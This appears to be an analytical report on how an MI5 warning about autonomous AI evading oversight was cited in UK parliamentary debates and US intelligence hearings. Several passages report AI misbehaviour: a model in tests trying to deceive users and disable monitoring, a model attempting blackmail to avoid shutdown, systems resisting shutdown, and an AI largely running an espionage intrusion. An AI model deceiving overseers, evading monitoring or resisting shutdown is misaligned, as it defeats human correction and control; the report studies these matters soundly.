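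In the Commons, one MP used McCallum's words without naming him. A written question of 9 December, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, asked the Technology Secretary whether she had considered mitigating certain AI risks, and described them in exactly McCallum's phrase, from "potential future" to "oversight and control". The MP is unlikely to have arrived at that wording independently, but a search for "MI5" would miss the question. By omitting McCallum's name, the MP also gave up the benefit of his reputation, which is supposed to be the reason for quoting him.

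Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, did not mention MI5 in his answer either. He wrote that models might behave in unintended ways, that many experts took seriously the loss of control that could result, and that AISI was tracking the abilities a system would need to evade human control. He also cited the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £15 million for research into AI systems that reliably follow human values.

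### A Commons debate without MI5

The following day, 10 December, MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Nobody named MI5, according to Parallel Parliament's record. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for their help and urged MPs to read its briefing. He quoted the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell to show that developers might lose control of their systems. He asked for an AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI.

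Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, cited tests in which one of OpenAI's models tried to deceive users and disable the mechanisms monitoring it. He wanted a global ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. MPs could therefore discuss loss of control in some detail and ask for strong measures against it without help from a security agency.

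MPs could also bring up hostile states without citing a security agency statement. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, told the MPs who had raised existential risk that it was naive "at best" to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI. He argued that Britain had to develop its own capabilities quickly.

Some MPs thought security had already crowded out other concerns. Shockat Adam, an independent, complained that in renaming AISI, the government had moved it away from bias, discrimination and human rights and towards cyber-crime and national security. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, said the new name undermined both safety and security. Adam's complaint is close to the claim about security agencies, but he blamed the government, not MI5, and the subjects he feared losing did not include control of autonomous AI, which AISI was still working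 on.

### The House of Lords Library restores the caveats

Lord Fairfax of Cameron had quoted McCallum's sentence in the question for the 8 January debate, so the House of Lords Library explained it in a briefing for peers. The Library reprinted the warning with all its caveats, down to the last line, "We're on the case". It omitted McCallum's remarks on terrorists and states, and started the quotation just after the words "while contending with today's threats", so a peer who read only the briefing would have seen MI5 warn only about autonomous AI.

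The Library also supplied the causes and remedies that McCallum had left out. It explained how misalignment could lead to loss of control, and noted that experts disagreed about when, if ever, the risk would become significant. It reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted the law to require tests before release. In a report the government had commissioned, RAND Europe recommended criteria for detecting loss of control and plans for containing it. The Centre for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, proposed that countries jointly set up off switches, and ControlAI wanted to ban superintelligence. All of these remedies concern the behaviour of AI systems and the companies that build or host them, and would do little to catch spies.

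Peers therefore had the full warning in a document written for them. When they dropped the caveats later that month, they probably did so because they lacked time or because the caveats weakened their point. A supplementary question in the Lords lasts less than a minute, and few people would use part of it to repeat a caveat about Hollywood.

### Earl Russell and Lord Hunt

On 22 January 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, told ministers that the head of MI5 had "recently" warned about AI. McCallum's speech was by then 14 weeks old. According to Parallel Parliament, Russell paraphrased him as saying it would be reckless to ignore AI's "ability to implement harm", particularly harm from autonomous systems "free of human oversight". McCallum had spoken of a potential for harm and of systems that *may* evade oversight, but Russell's version made it sound as though systems were already evading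 it.

Russell turned next to a cyber espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic had detected. As Mohamed had told the Commons in December, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 targets, and the AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the intrusion by itself. This was a case of hostile actors using an AI system, not of a system escaping the people directing it. Russell nevertheless used the campaign to show how much an AI system could now do unaided, and asked what "specific mechanisms" ministers were setting up to keep people in control. He did not mention China or ask for better defences against spies.

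Lord Leong, replying for the government, offered no mechanism. He said that every leap forward had met with doubters, citing the Moon landing and Henry Ford's cars, then described £500 million of investment in British AI and new zones where companies could experiment. Earlier in the same session, he had assured a different peer that AISI did "all the necessary tests" before any product came out, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, another site that republishes Hansard. That claim was too strong, since AISI depends on companies choosing to give it access.

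Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, quoted McCallum four days later, on 26 January. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, he used McCallum's exact words, including "potential future", but he too left out the remarks about hype and Hollywood. He applied the quotation to superintelligent AI, which McCallum had not discussed. He then added a warning from AISI that the worst case was "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

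The AISI warning that Lord Hunt cited matched MI5's much more closely than the espionage campaign Earl Russell had cited, because both warnings concern systems that escape human control. AISI's warning was also more severe, since McCallum had not described anything as catastrophic or irreversible. The transcript has an ellipsis where AISI had written "unintended behaviour". Without those words, which identify the model's own conduct as the cause, a listener could think a hacker or a careless operator was to blame.

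Hunt asked the government to start talking to other countries about safety controls. The minister replied that Hunt was right to mention AISI's research, which the government took "very seriously", but did not mention MI5. DSIT runs AISI and can discuss its published findings at length, whereas MI5 answers to the Home Secretary and had published little beyond a few sentences, so a peer who wants a useful reply from a science minister probably does better by citing AISI.

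The two peers asked for similar things despite their different evidence. Russell used the espionage case, a hostile-actor example, to ask for a loss-of-control remedy, where framing theory would predict a request for stronger cyber-defences or action against China. Coding his question as only hostile-actor or only loss-of-control would miss this combination, which is the most interesting thing about it.

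### Later debates go on without the quotation

On 29 January, three days after quoting McCallum, Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Neither he nor anyone else mentioned MI5 in the record that Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces. He repeated AISI's warning and restored the phrase "unintended behaviour". He also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the "almost unimaginable power" that humanity was about to receive, and cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Amodei and Hassabis were more useful authorities for a moratorium because McCallum had not recommended stopping anything.

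Several speakers described misalignment without relying on an agency's statement. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, explained that a system might learn to gather resources and resist shutdown because this helped it reach its goals. Lord Tarassenko, an independent crossbench peer, thought nobody could enforce a moratorium. He wanted ministers to consult on giving AISI a legal power to make companies open their models for testing.

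Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, accepted that a superintelligent AI might pursue objectives different from people's, but he worried even more that a rogue state or terrorist group, such as North Korea or al-Qaeda, would build one first if the West held back. He therefore opposed a one-sided moratorium, but supported heavy spending on checking that models are aligned and on research into kill switches. Spencer had made much the same argument about hostile states in December. Both men used it to oppose restrictions on AI development, and neither cited MI5, so legislators evidently do not need a security agency to shift a debate from runaway AI to hostile states and terrorists.

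Two more speakers mentioned the espionage campaign. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee did name China, but then asked the government to treat extinction risk from superintelligence as a national security priority and to lead efforts to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, mentioned the campaign just before quoting Bengio on AI systems that show signs of self-preservation. Including Mohamed and Earl Russell, four speakers in two months cited a foreign intelligence operation and then asked for tighter control of AI itself.

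Baroness Lloyd replied that AISI works with the Home Office, the NCSC and other national security organisations to share its evidence on the most serious AI risks. On that account, some of what a security agency knows about loss of control comes from a science department. A peer who quotes both MI5 and AISI, as Lord Hunt did in his earlier question, may therefore be citing the same evidence twice.

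On 3 February, peers cited newer sources, and nobody mentioned MI5. The questioner asked for regulation and independent testing before and after release, citing a warning about the speed of AI that the head of the International Monetary Fund had given at Davos. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief (2026), another speaker cited the second *International AI Safety Report*, published that morning, and proposed an expert commission on superintelligence. The minister replied that AISI tests models for deception and the ability to copy themselves.

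Meanwhile, MPs were still using the phrase about evading control, but they were now taking their language from DSIT. On 5 March, Narayan, a junior science minister, answered one question about how his department defined loss of control and another about how departments would prepare for it. Both answers began by saying that AISI was studying the abilities that could help AI to evade control, "as well the propensity of models to engage in misaligned actions". On 18 March, an MP repeated that passage, including the missing "as", in a question about how AISI would learn about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. The text of both answers and the 18 March question is on Parallel Parliament.

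No one cited MI5 even when the Lords took a question on AI and national security on 16 June. The US government had just cut off access to two powerful Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the peers recorded by Westminster Brief mostly discussed British dependence on American technology. One speaker wanted AISI to set red lines for AI systems used in Britain. Another wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch, because it had found ways around Fable's safeguards that might let users obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister cited the NCSC, a security agency, for its practical advice to companies on cyber-defence. The session spent far more time on misuse than on misalignment, to which she gave a single sentence. If a security agency influenced that emphasis, it did not do so through a quotation from McCallum.

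### What ControlAI contributed

Outside the 8 January debate, speakers and questioners in these exchanges named MI5 as a source only three times: in HL11251, Earl Russell's question and Lord Hunt's question. ControlAI came up more regularly. Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it for its support on 29 January, and Lord Clement-Jones set out its proposals in the same debate. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, noticed its staff in the public gallery on 10 December. Lord Fairfax also thanked it for help with his speech on 8 January, according to Westminster Brief.

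In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's García Martínez reports that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025, five months before McCallum's speech. The speech therefore cannot have introduced them to the idea that AI might escape control.

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* takes credit for two Lords debates, presumably those of 8 and 29 January, since Baroness Foster called the later one the second on the subject within a month. ControlAI is looking for donors, so it has reason to overstate its influence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* goes further and says the group "spearheaded" both debates, but its writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. The thanks in Hansard are better evidence, because the peers offered them unprompted and in public.

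Some of the wording also seems to come from the campaign. Baroness Foster described superintelligence as systems capable of "compromising our national security and upending international stability". In March, a supporter of ControlAI proposed an amendment to a cyber-security bill. The amendment's definition of superintelligence, as quoted by ControlAI, covers systems that "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Foster spoke almost two months before the amendment appeared, so both versions probably come from ControlAI's briefings. The phrase "escape human oversight" resembles McCallum's wording, but it is too ordinary to show that anyone copied him.

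Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI says publicly that it advises parliamentarians on legislation, amendments and debates. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI later wrote a bill against superintelligence, which Sobel introduced.

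It is therefore hard to credit MI5 with moving the Lords. The campaign started earlier, and Lord Hunt's request for international controls was close to its programme and absent from McCallum's speech. MI5 could still have helped the campaign by making loss of control more respectable to discuss, as the rival claim holds. But the peers who spoke on 29 January could cite AISI, prize-winning scientists and the heads of AI companies, and they made their case without citing MI5.

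Neither MI5 nor ControlAI seems to have had much effect on what ministers said. In their answers, ministers kept returning to AISI, existing regulators and investment. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* offers one possible reason. In disclosures covering the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, it counts 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at DSIT, none with ControlAI. Industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. According to the paper, such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job and do not prove undue influence.

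Earl Russell is the legislator most likely to have been prompted by MI5 itself. He named no campaign group, did not use the word superintelligence and built his question around McCallum's warning. But a week later Lord Clement-Jones, a ControlAI supporter from the same party, described the Anthropic case in almost the same words as Russell, as a "large-scale cyber espionage campaign using agentic AI". The two men may have worked from the same briefing, or each may have read Anthropic's announcement.

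## The House of Lords debate of 8 January 2026

Parliament's fullest discussion of McCallum's warning took place on 8 January 2026, in a debate that Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had requested. It was a question for short debate, a format in which peers make brief speeches, a minister replies and nobody votes. Thirteen people spoke in 52 minutes. In his question, Lord Fairfax quoted McCallum's sentence about autonomous systems and asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable".

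The table below lists each speech in speaking order, coded from the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2026). The main threat is the danger the speaker treated as most serious, even if they mentioned another first.

| Speaker | Names MI5 | Main threat | Other authorities | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax (Conservative) | Yes | Loss of control of superintelligence, ending in extinction | Statement on extinction risk; Anthropic's chief executive | Prohibit superintelligence in Britain and by international agreement |
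| Lord Colgrain (Conservative) | No | Malicious use, such as deepfakes and fraud | None | Regulation that does not impede growth |
| Baroness Kidron (crossbench) | No | Dependence on foreign suppliers; unaccountable design | Unnamed experts; US national security strategy | British control of critical systems; more power for AISI |
| Baroness Foster (non-affiliated) | Yes | Loss of control, as the worst kind of unintended harm | Geoffrey Hinton; a conference declaration | Regulation and a plan for the risks |
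| Lord Goldsmith (Conservative) | No | Loss of control of superintelligence | Statement on extinction risk; an open letter; Anthropic's chief executive | Prohibit superintelligence until people can control it |
| Baroness Bennett (Green) | No | Fragile infrastructure; too much trust in AI | Unnamed experts; a think tank | Nothing specific |
| Baroness Browning (Conservative) | No | A wide range of social and financial harms | Institution of Engineering and Technology | A timetable for action |
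| Baroness Cass (crossbench) | No | Loss of control of superintelligence | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | Legislation |
| Baroness Ritchie (Labour) | No | Loss of control of self-improving AI | Statement on extinction risk; Anthropic's chief scientist; OpenAI; ControlAI | Regulation and accountability |
| Baroness Harding (Conservative) | Yes | Loss of control of AGI | The Warnock report, as a model | An ethical inquiry |
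| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | No | Loss of control | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Mustafa Suleyman; Institution of Engineering and Technology | Binding legislation; AI skills; sustainability |
| Viscount Camrose (Conservative) | Yes | Loss of control through misalignment | Vladimir Putin; House of Lords Library | A shared definition of AGI; global standards; work on alignment |
| Lord Leong (Labour, for the government) | Yes | None; control comes first, but most of the reply is about growth | Unnamed experts | None |

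### Who cited whom

Five speakers named MI5. Six cited an identifiable AI scientist or company leader: Fairfax, Foster, Goldsmith, Cass, Ritchie and Clement-Jones. Only Fairfax and Foster did both. Kidron, Bennett and Leong mentioned experts without naming them, and including these three speakers would raise the second count from six to nine.

None of the peers said much about MI5. Lord Fairfax mentioned McCallum's warning in one sentence, then said that it "only follows on from" warnings by Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company chiefs. His speech left out the words "potential future", which he had kept in his question. He also recommended *Ex Machina*, a film in which an AI stops people from unplugging it, although McCallum had disclaimed Hollywood scenarios. Baroness Foster borrowed McCallum's word "reckless" and, like Lord Hunt later that month, applied his warning to superintelligence.

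The other authorities were less varied than the table suggests. Fairfax, Goldsmith and Ritchie all relied on the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fairfax introduced it in almost the same words that open ControlAI's campaign statement, listing Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives in the same order. Five peers used statements, experiments or discoveries from one AI company, Anthropic, as evidence of danger, so it featured in that role as often as MI5 did in the whole debate.

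Baroness Browning and Lord Clement-Jones both drew on a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body. Browning read out its view that AI safety must cover "financial, societal, reputational and risks to mental health". Clement-Jones then asked ministers for a definition of safety covering the same four things. His request can be traced to the briefing more directly than any request can be traced to MI5.

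### Four of five, and four of eight

Loss of control was the main threat in four of the five speeches that named MI5 (80%) and in four of the eight that did not (50%). This points towards the rival claim, that agency authority makes the subject more respectable, rather than the main one. Lord Colgrain, the only peer who treated malicious use as the main threat, did not mention MI5.

However, the gap depends on how two speeches are coded. Baroness Foster spent about as long on AI toys and chatbots as on superintelligence. Baroness Harding raised loss of control in one sentence before turning to ethics. If a second coder put both speeches in another category, the share would be two of five (40%) among speeches that named MI5 and four of eight (50%) among the others.

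Chance could also produce the original gap. There are 1,287 ways to choose five speeches from 13. If eight of the 13 are about loss of control, 406 of those choices include at least four of the eight. So if the five speeches that mention MI5 were chosen at random, at least four of them would be about loss of control 32% of the time.

A larger debate of the same kind would not settle the matter either, because everyone who took part already knew what MI5 had said. The Government Whips Office published the question, including the quotation, above an empty list of speakers. Kennedy, the government's chief whip, explains in *Lords Speaker's Lists* that peers add their own names to such lists. A peer worried about AI that evades control had a good reason to sign up, while one who wanted to discuss Russian hackers might have waited for another debate. The peers who took part were therefore probably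 more interested in loss of control than most of the House.

MI5 could have influenced a speech that didn't mention it. Baroness Cass, speaking eighth, said she could "discard some of my quotes" because others had already used them. If one of those quotes was McCallum's, a test of his influence based on mentions would misclassify her speech. Two of the five speakers who named MI5 had little choice, because Fairfax had written the question and Leong had to answer it.

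Nine of the 13 speakers, all but Colgrain, Bennett, Harding and Leong, are on ControlAI's list of supporters. Seven of the nine (78%) treated loss of control as the main threat, compared with one of the other four (25%). A focus on loss of control was therefore more closely associated with supporting the campaign than with naming MI5. The next table groups the speakers by both factors.

| Speakers | Named MI5 | Did not name MI5 |
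|---|---|---|
| ControlAI supporters | 3 of 3 on loss of control | 4 of 6 |
| Others | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The speeches that named MI5 still have the higher share in both rows. But recoding Foster's speech would make the shares in the top row equal, and recoding Harding's would do the same in the bottom row. The list also has no dates, so some of the nine may have signed after the debate, perhaps because of what they heard there.

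### The argument from the people who build it

Lord Fairfax argued that AI companies were racing to build something more intelligent than people, despite admitting it might kill them. He said superintelligence could arrive as early as 2030 and that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. He was particularly worried about machines that improve themselves, because each improvement could speed up the next. He thought there might be only five years to act, and Baroness Cass feared there might be fewer.

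Other peers gave reasons why control might fail. Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI systems instead of building them piece by piece, so even the developers do not understand them. Lord Goldsmith quoted Anthropic's chief executive as saying that people understood "maybe" 3% of how the systems work. Baroness Ritchie, crediting briefings from ControlAI, told the minister that "no technical solution is in sight", and quoted OpenAI's view that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it.

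Lord Goldsmith cited an Anthropic experiment in which an AI system tried to blackmail an engineer after being told it would be shut down. He called the experiment a "glimpse of what losing control looks like". It is good evidence of misalignment, since nobody asked the system to blackmail anyone, but weaker evidence about loss of control, which also requires ability and opportunity.

Much of this was argument from authority, which Baroness Cass put most plainly when she said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". Such warnings carry some weight because a company that admits its product could be dangerous invites regulation. But a warning that a product may soon outthink everyone also advertises its power, and an executive's numerical estimate of the chance of extinction is still an opinion.

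The House of Lords Library had given peers a more cautious account. It said experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, though AISI had found that some of the necessary capabilities were improving. Nobody mentioned that agreement in the debate. It would not have refuted Fairfax's argument, which was about the next five years, but it would have distinguished what AI systems could already do from what he expected them to do.

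Lord Goldsmith made the most practical suggestions for enforcing a ban. The most advanced systems need chips that only a few machines in the world can make, and these chips go into very large data centres. He argued that governments could therefore watch a small number of places. He asked who should have access to the chips and whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do. Goldsmith wanted chip restrictions to control the technology itself, whereas such restrictions are usually meant to hold back a rival state.

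### Foreign suppliers, power cuts and fraud

Baroness Kidron used the language of the question in agreeing that AI might evade human control, but she moved the cause from the machine to the institutions around it. She said it would happen because people had built systems in which nobody was responsible, could see clearly or could step in soon enough, not because AI "suddenly becomes clever".

Kidron's main example was a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had awarded that week to Palantir, a US data company, for help with operational decisions. She said that Britain was coming to depend on a few foreign suppliers whose systems it could neither inspect nor leave, while the US government openly put America first. An unnamed security expert had described this to her as economic warfare against "adversaries and allies alike". She wanted audits carried out in Britain, public contracts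 that built up British companies, and "the ultimate power to say no".

Kidron's speech was about national security, but she was worried about Britain's closest ally acting through ordinary contracts. Neither a hostile-actor frame nor a misalignment frame describes that well. Her remedies would also only partly address loss of control. Buying British systems would not help by itself, because a British model can be as misaligned as an American one. The power to inspect a system and switch it off would help regardless of who built it.

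Baroness Bennett doubted the premise of the debate, saying that there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI and that a growing number of experts thought large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would never reach it without at least a physical body. Even if they are right, an AI agent does not need a body or human-level intelligence to enter a network that nobody told it to enter. So her doubts count more against Fairfax's prediction of superintelligence than against McCallum's narrower warning.

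She was more concerned about what happens when AI stops working. A power cut in Berlin the previous Saturday had affected 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes, and many still had no electricity on Wednesday. A government-funded trial in Northumberland was to use AI to predict flash floods in six river catchments. The service might do better than older models, but it would fail without electricity and data, perhaps during a storm, when people needed it.

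Bennett, the most sceptical speaker in the debate, ended by discussing the temptation to treat a computer's judgment as infallible, which the House of Lords Library calls automation bias. This is one route to loss of control, though she did not call it that, so a coder who searched the speeches only for references to runaway machines would miss it.

Lord Colgrain came closest to fitting the claim about security agencies. He called national security "perhaps the most pressing issue" and wanted to stop people from using AI for crime. But his examples were deepfake images and fraud, which are more a matter for the police than for MI5, and much of his speech was about business. He complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled, leaving companies unsure what to prepare for.

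### A Warnock inquiry for AI

Baroness Harding wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to do for AI what Mary Warnock's inquiry did for embryo research. In 1982 the government asked Warnock, a philosopher, to examine the ethics of human fertilisation and embryology, and her inquiry produced the rule that researchers may not keep a human embryo beyond 14 days. Embryos then survived in the laboratory for only a couple of days, so the limit was in place long before anyone could reach it, and it has lasted for 40 years. Harding said that AISI studied what models do, but that somebody also needed to decide what they should do.

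Harding made the clearest use of MI5's reputation in the debate when she introduced the fear that AI could get out of control as one "expressed by the head of MI5 no less". The phrase "no less" implies that the source makes the fear more credible. She is not on ControlAI's list of supporters, so she is a better example for the rival claim than Fairfax, who had the group's help with his speech. But she had signed up for a debate on the subject, which suggests she was already interested in it.

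The comparison with embryos has limits. Fourteen days is easy to measure, but as Viscount Camrose complained, governments, companies and researchers all use "AGI" to mean different things. An inquiry could hardly draw a line at AGI before people agreed what it was. Also, British law could bind British embryo laboratories, but most of the leading AI companies are American. An inquiry might still settle smaller questions, such as which decisions a public body should never leave to an AI system.

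The minister did not respond to the idea, so Harding put it to the government again on 26 January. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that Baroness Lloyd began her answer with AISI and the science, the work Harding had just called insufficient. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones told peers three days later that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it.

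### Lord Leong's reply

Lord Leong began with the remarks by McCallum, the head of MI5. He said they showed that advanced AI was "more than just a technical matter" and had become relevant to national security, the economy and public safety. He described the warning as being about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He was the only speaker to repeat any of McCallum's caveats. They suited him because, if McCallum was asking people to think ahead responsibly, the government could say that it was already doing so.

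He then said that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and that developers were using the results to strengthen their safeguards. His one example was protection against cyber risks, not loss of control. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but AISI had no legal power to keep it off the market.

The measure aimed most directly at misalignment was the Alignment Project, with its fund of up to £15 million, and it was the nearest he came to answering Baroness Ritchie's question about a technical solution. Though tiny for a government, the sum is substantial for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the previous year's spending on technical alignment and oversight by Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, at about $12 million. By 20 February the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the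 UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

The Sovereign AI Unit had around £500 million to help British AI start-ups, about 33 times the original alignment fund. The two figures do not fully compare spending on growth and safety, because AISI has its own budget. But the unit has little to do with control, though Leong included it in his answer to a question about control. Owning a share of the industry might reduce the dependence that Kidron described. She was unconvinced, and told him that British companies kept complaining to her that American ones dominated the discussions. Leong said that Britain's goal was resilience and "not total self-reliance", since American companies supplied most of the frontier models.

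Lord Leong said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use". For instance, equality law applies when an employer uses AI to choose between job applicants. This approach works reasonably well when the harm comes from how a customer uses a system, but badly for misalignment, because a model could misbehave in its developer's laboratory before it has any customers. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether the approach gave developers "a free pass". Leong replied that AI had many levels, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still consulting on which of them to regulate.

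When Kidron pressed him again, he said he personally thought it would be very difficult for one bill to cover everything. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, had told MPs much the same in December, as the House of Lords Library had noted. But Labour's 2024 manifesto had made a narrower promise of binding rules for the handful of companies that make the most powerful models, and several peers had reminded him of it. His objection to a single bill covering all of AI did not explain why there was still no law for those companies.

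Lord Fairfax had asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatened humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Leong accepted none of these requests but did not argue against them, and he never used the word "extinction". He praised Lord Goldsmith, who had also asked for a prohibition, for pointing out the advantages of AI. Goldsmith had done so in one sentence and then devoted the rest of his speech to the dangers.

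Leong could have argued that a ban in Britain alone would leave American and Chinese companies free to continue, and that nobody has agreed how to tell when a system is about to become superintelligent. Fairfax could have answered that the international agreement was meant to address the first problem, and that Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London. Their deeper disagreement was about timing. Leong's measures rely on research being able to make more powerful systems controllable as companies build them, and he warned against "overcorrecting against innovation" before the science was clear. Fairfax thought that by then people might no longer be able to stop development.

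In the terms of securitisation theory, Fairfax presented a threat to survival and asked for an exceptional measure. Leong accepted that the subject was a matter of national security but offered research grants, investment and existing law. In a written answer of 21 January, published on Parallel Parliament, his colleague Kanishka Narayan similarly listed loss of control of autonomous systems with chemical and biological weapons among AI risks with "serious security implications". Ministers were willing to call loss of control a security risk, but they did not offer the measures that Fairfax wanted.

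It did not lead Leong to focus on spies and terrorists either. He spent most of his 13 minutes on investment, skills, computing power and Britain's place in the industry, so if anything drew attention away from misaligned AI in his reply, it was economic growth. The government's position was the same three weeks later. In the 29 January debate on an international moratorium, the government again left most AI systems to existing regulators "at the point of use", according to the record on Parallel Parliament.

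## The US intelligence chiefs before Congress in March 2026

About ten weeks after the Lords debate, five American intelligence chiefs presented the Annual Threat Assessment in public, to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March 2026 and to its House counterpart the next day. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told both committees that people had to stay in control of machines that might act against Americans on their own. None of the senators who questioned her in open session asked her to explain this.

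The written assessment came out on the day of the Senate hearing. ODNI's press release, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), presents it as the joint view of all the agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2026) lists the other witnesses as the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and the acting head of the NSA. Gabbard gave the only opening statement, which lasted about 22 minutes. The chairman, Tom Cotton, then allowed each senator one seven-minute round, according to the transcript in Rev's *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026). Thirteen senators asked questions before the committee moved to a closed session. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Hearing* (2026), its chairman, Rick Crawford, said that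 the open part of the House hearing was streamed and entirely unclassified.

### What the officials wrote and said about AI

Gabbard spent about a minute and a half of her 22 minutes on AI. The table covers the AI passages in her statements and those that Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes or paraphrases from the written assessment.

| Passage | Where it appears | Source of the danger | AI outside human control? |
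|---|---|---|---|
| AI will speed up cyber threats | Statements | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups | No |
| An AI tool helped extort hospitals, governments and religious institutions in August 2025 | Statements | Unnamed "cyber actors" | No |
| China is the most capable competitor in AI | Both | China | No |
| Other powers' progress in AI challenges American advantages | Assessment | Rival states, above all China | No |
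| AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts | Both | Nobody named | No |
| Adopting AI at scale poses serious risks | Statements | Nobody named | Unclear |
| Developers need to reduce the dangers of autonomy in warfare before wide deployment | Assessment | The technology | Possibly |
| People must remain in control of machines that may act against American interests | Statements | The machines | Yes |

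In four of the eight rows, the danger comes from a foreign state or from criminals, which fits the claim about security agencies. Defense One called the August 2025 extortion "China-run", although Gabbard did not name a country in any version of her statement.

The passages on China also suggest a remedy. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), an outside analysis, describes the assessment as a sign that the US now treats AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power. Kozlowskyj expects it to increase pressure on the government to reconsider its cuts to research and its investment in AI and chip manufacturing. Framing theory predicts this link, since a country that fears falling behind a rival has a reason to spend more, but that remedy would not make an American model easier to control.

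Gabbard (2026) wrote in her prepared Senate statement that it would be critical to keep people in control of how AI is used, and of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This wording describes machines acting without human direction. She used almost the same wording when she spoke to the Senate and in the House version, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026).

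Gabbard may not have meant loss of control as AI researchers use the term. Her sentence ends with "across all domains", a phrase she also used for the modernisation of China's armed forces, so she may have been thinking of autonomous weapons, including an enemy's. She gave no example of losing control and did not say what might cause it or how to prevent it. Ken McCallum's warning was longer and more clearly about systems not directed by an enemy, so a legislator would have found it much easier to build a speech on than Gabbard's single sentence.

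Gabbard's sentence about control was also a recommendation, not a finding. In the Senate, she introduced many of her claims with "the IC assesses", marking them as judgments of the intelligence community. She used those words for China's position in AI and for the speed at which AI was improving, but not for the recommendation about control. Quoting her as saying that American intelligence considered loss of control likely would overstate what she said.

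The warning about autonomy in warfare has a clearer remedy, which Defense One describes as careful human engineering before such systems come into wide use. This advice is for developers, and it would apply to American weapons as much as Chinese ones. The passage on targeting could also cover the United States, because the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis since 2017.

Gabbard's prepared text for the Senate also separated the risks of AI from the race with China. The sentence begins "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S." and goes on to say that adopting AI at scale poses risks. A "not" is almost certainly missing, and the point seems to be that AI would be dangerous even if America stayed ahead. In both hearings, Gabbard dropped the clause about China and called the risks "serious".

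### What had changed since 2025

The 2025 assessment treated AI mostly as a tool of rival states. According to Defense One, it mentioned Russian deepfakes without explaining their purpose and paid more attention to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones. It also described a Chinese national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Defense One's account doesn't mention AI acting on its own, so the language about autonomous machines and weapons may have been new in 2026.

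The 2026 assessment and the Senate hearing also included no meaningful mention of election interference or disinformation by AI, according to Defense One. In 2024, the annual assessment had warned that governments would use generative AI for repression abroad, and officials at the accompanying hearing had discussed AI and elections at some length. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia was using AI tools in its influence campaigns in Ukraine. Brett Holmgren, a State Department intelligence official, said that generative AI would make election interference easier for groups with few resources.

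Between 2024 and 2026, the intelligence agencies wrote more about AI, added a little about autonomous systems and stopped mentioning one of the most familiar ways a hostile state could use AI. The claim that agencies steer attention towards hostile actors does not predict that omission.

### Two mentions of AI from thirteen senators

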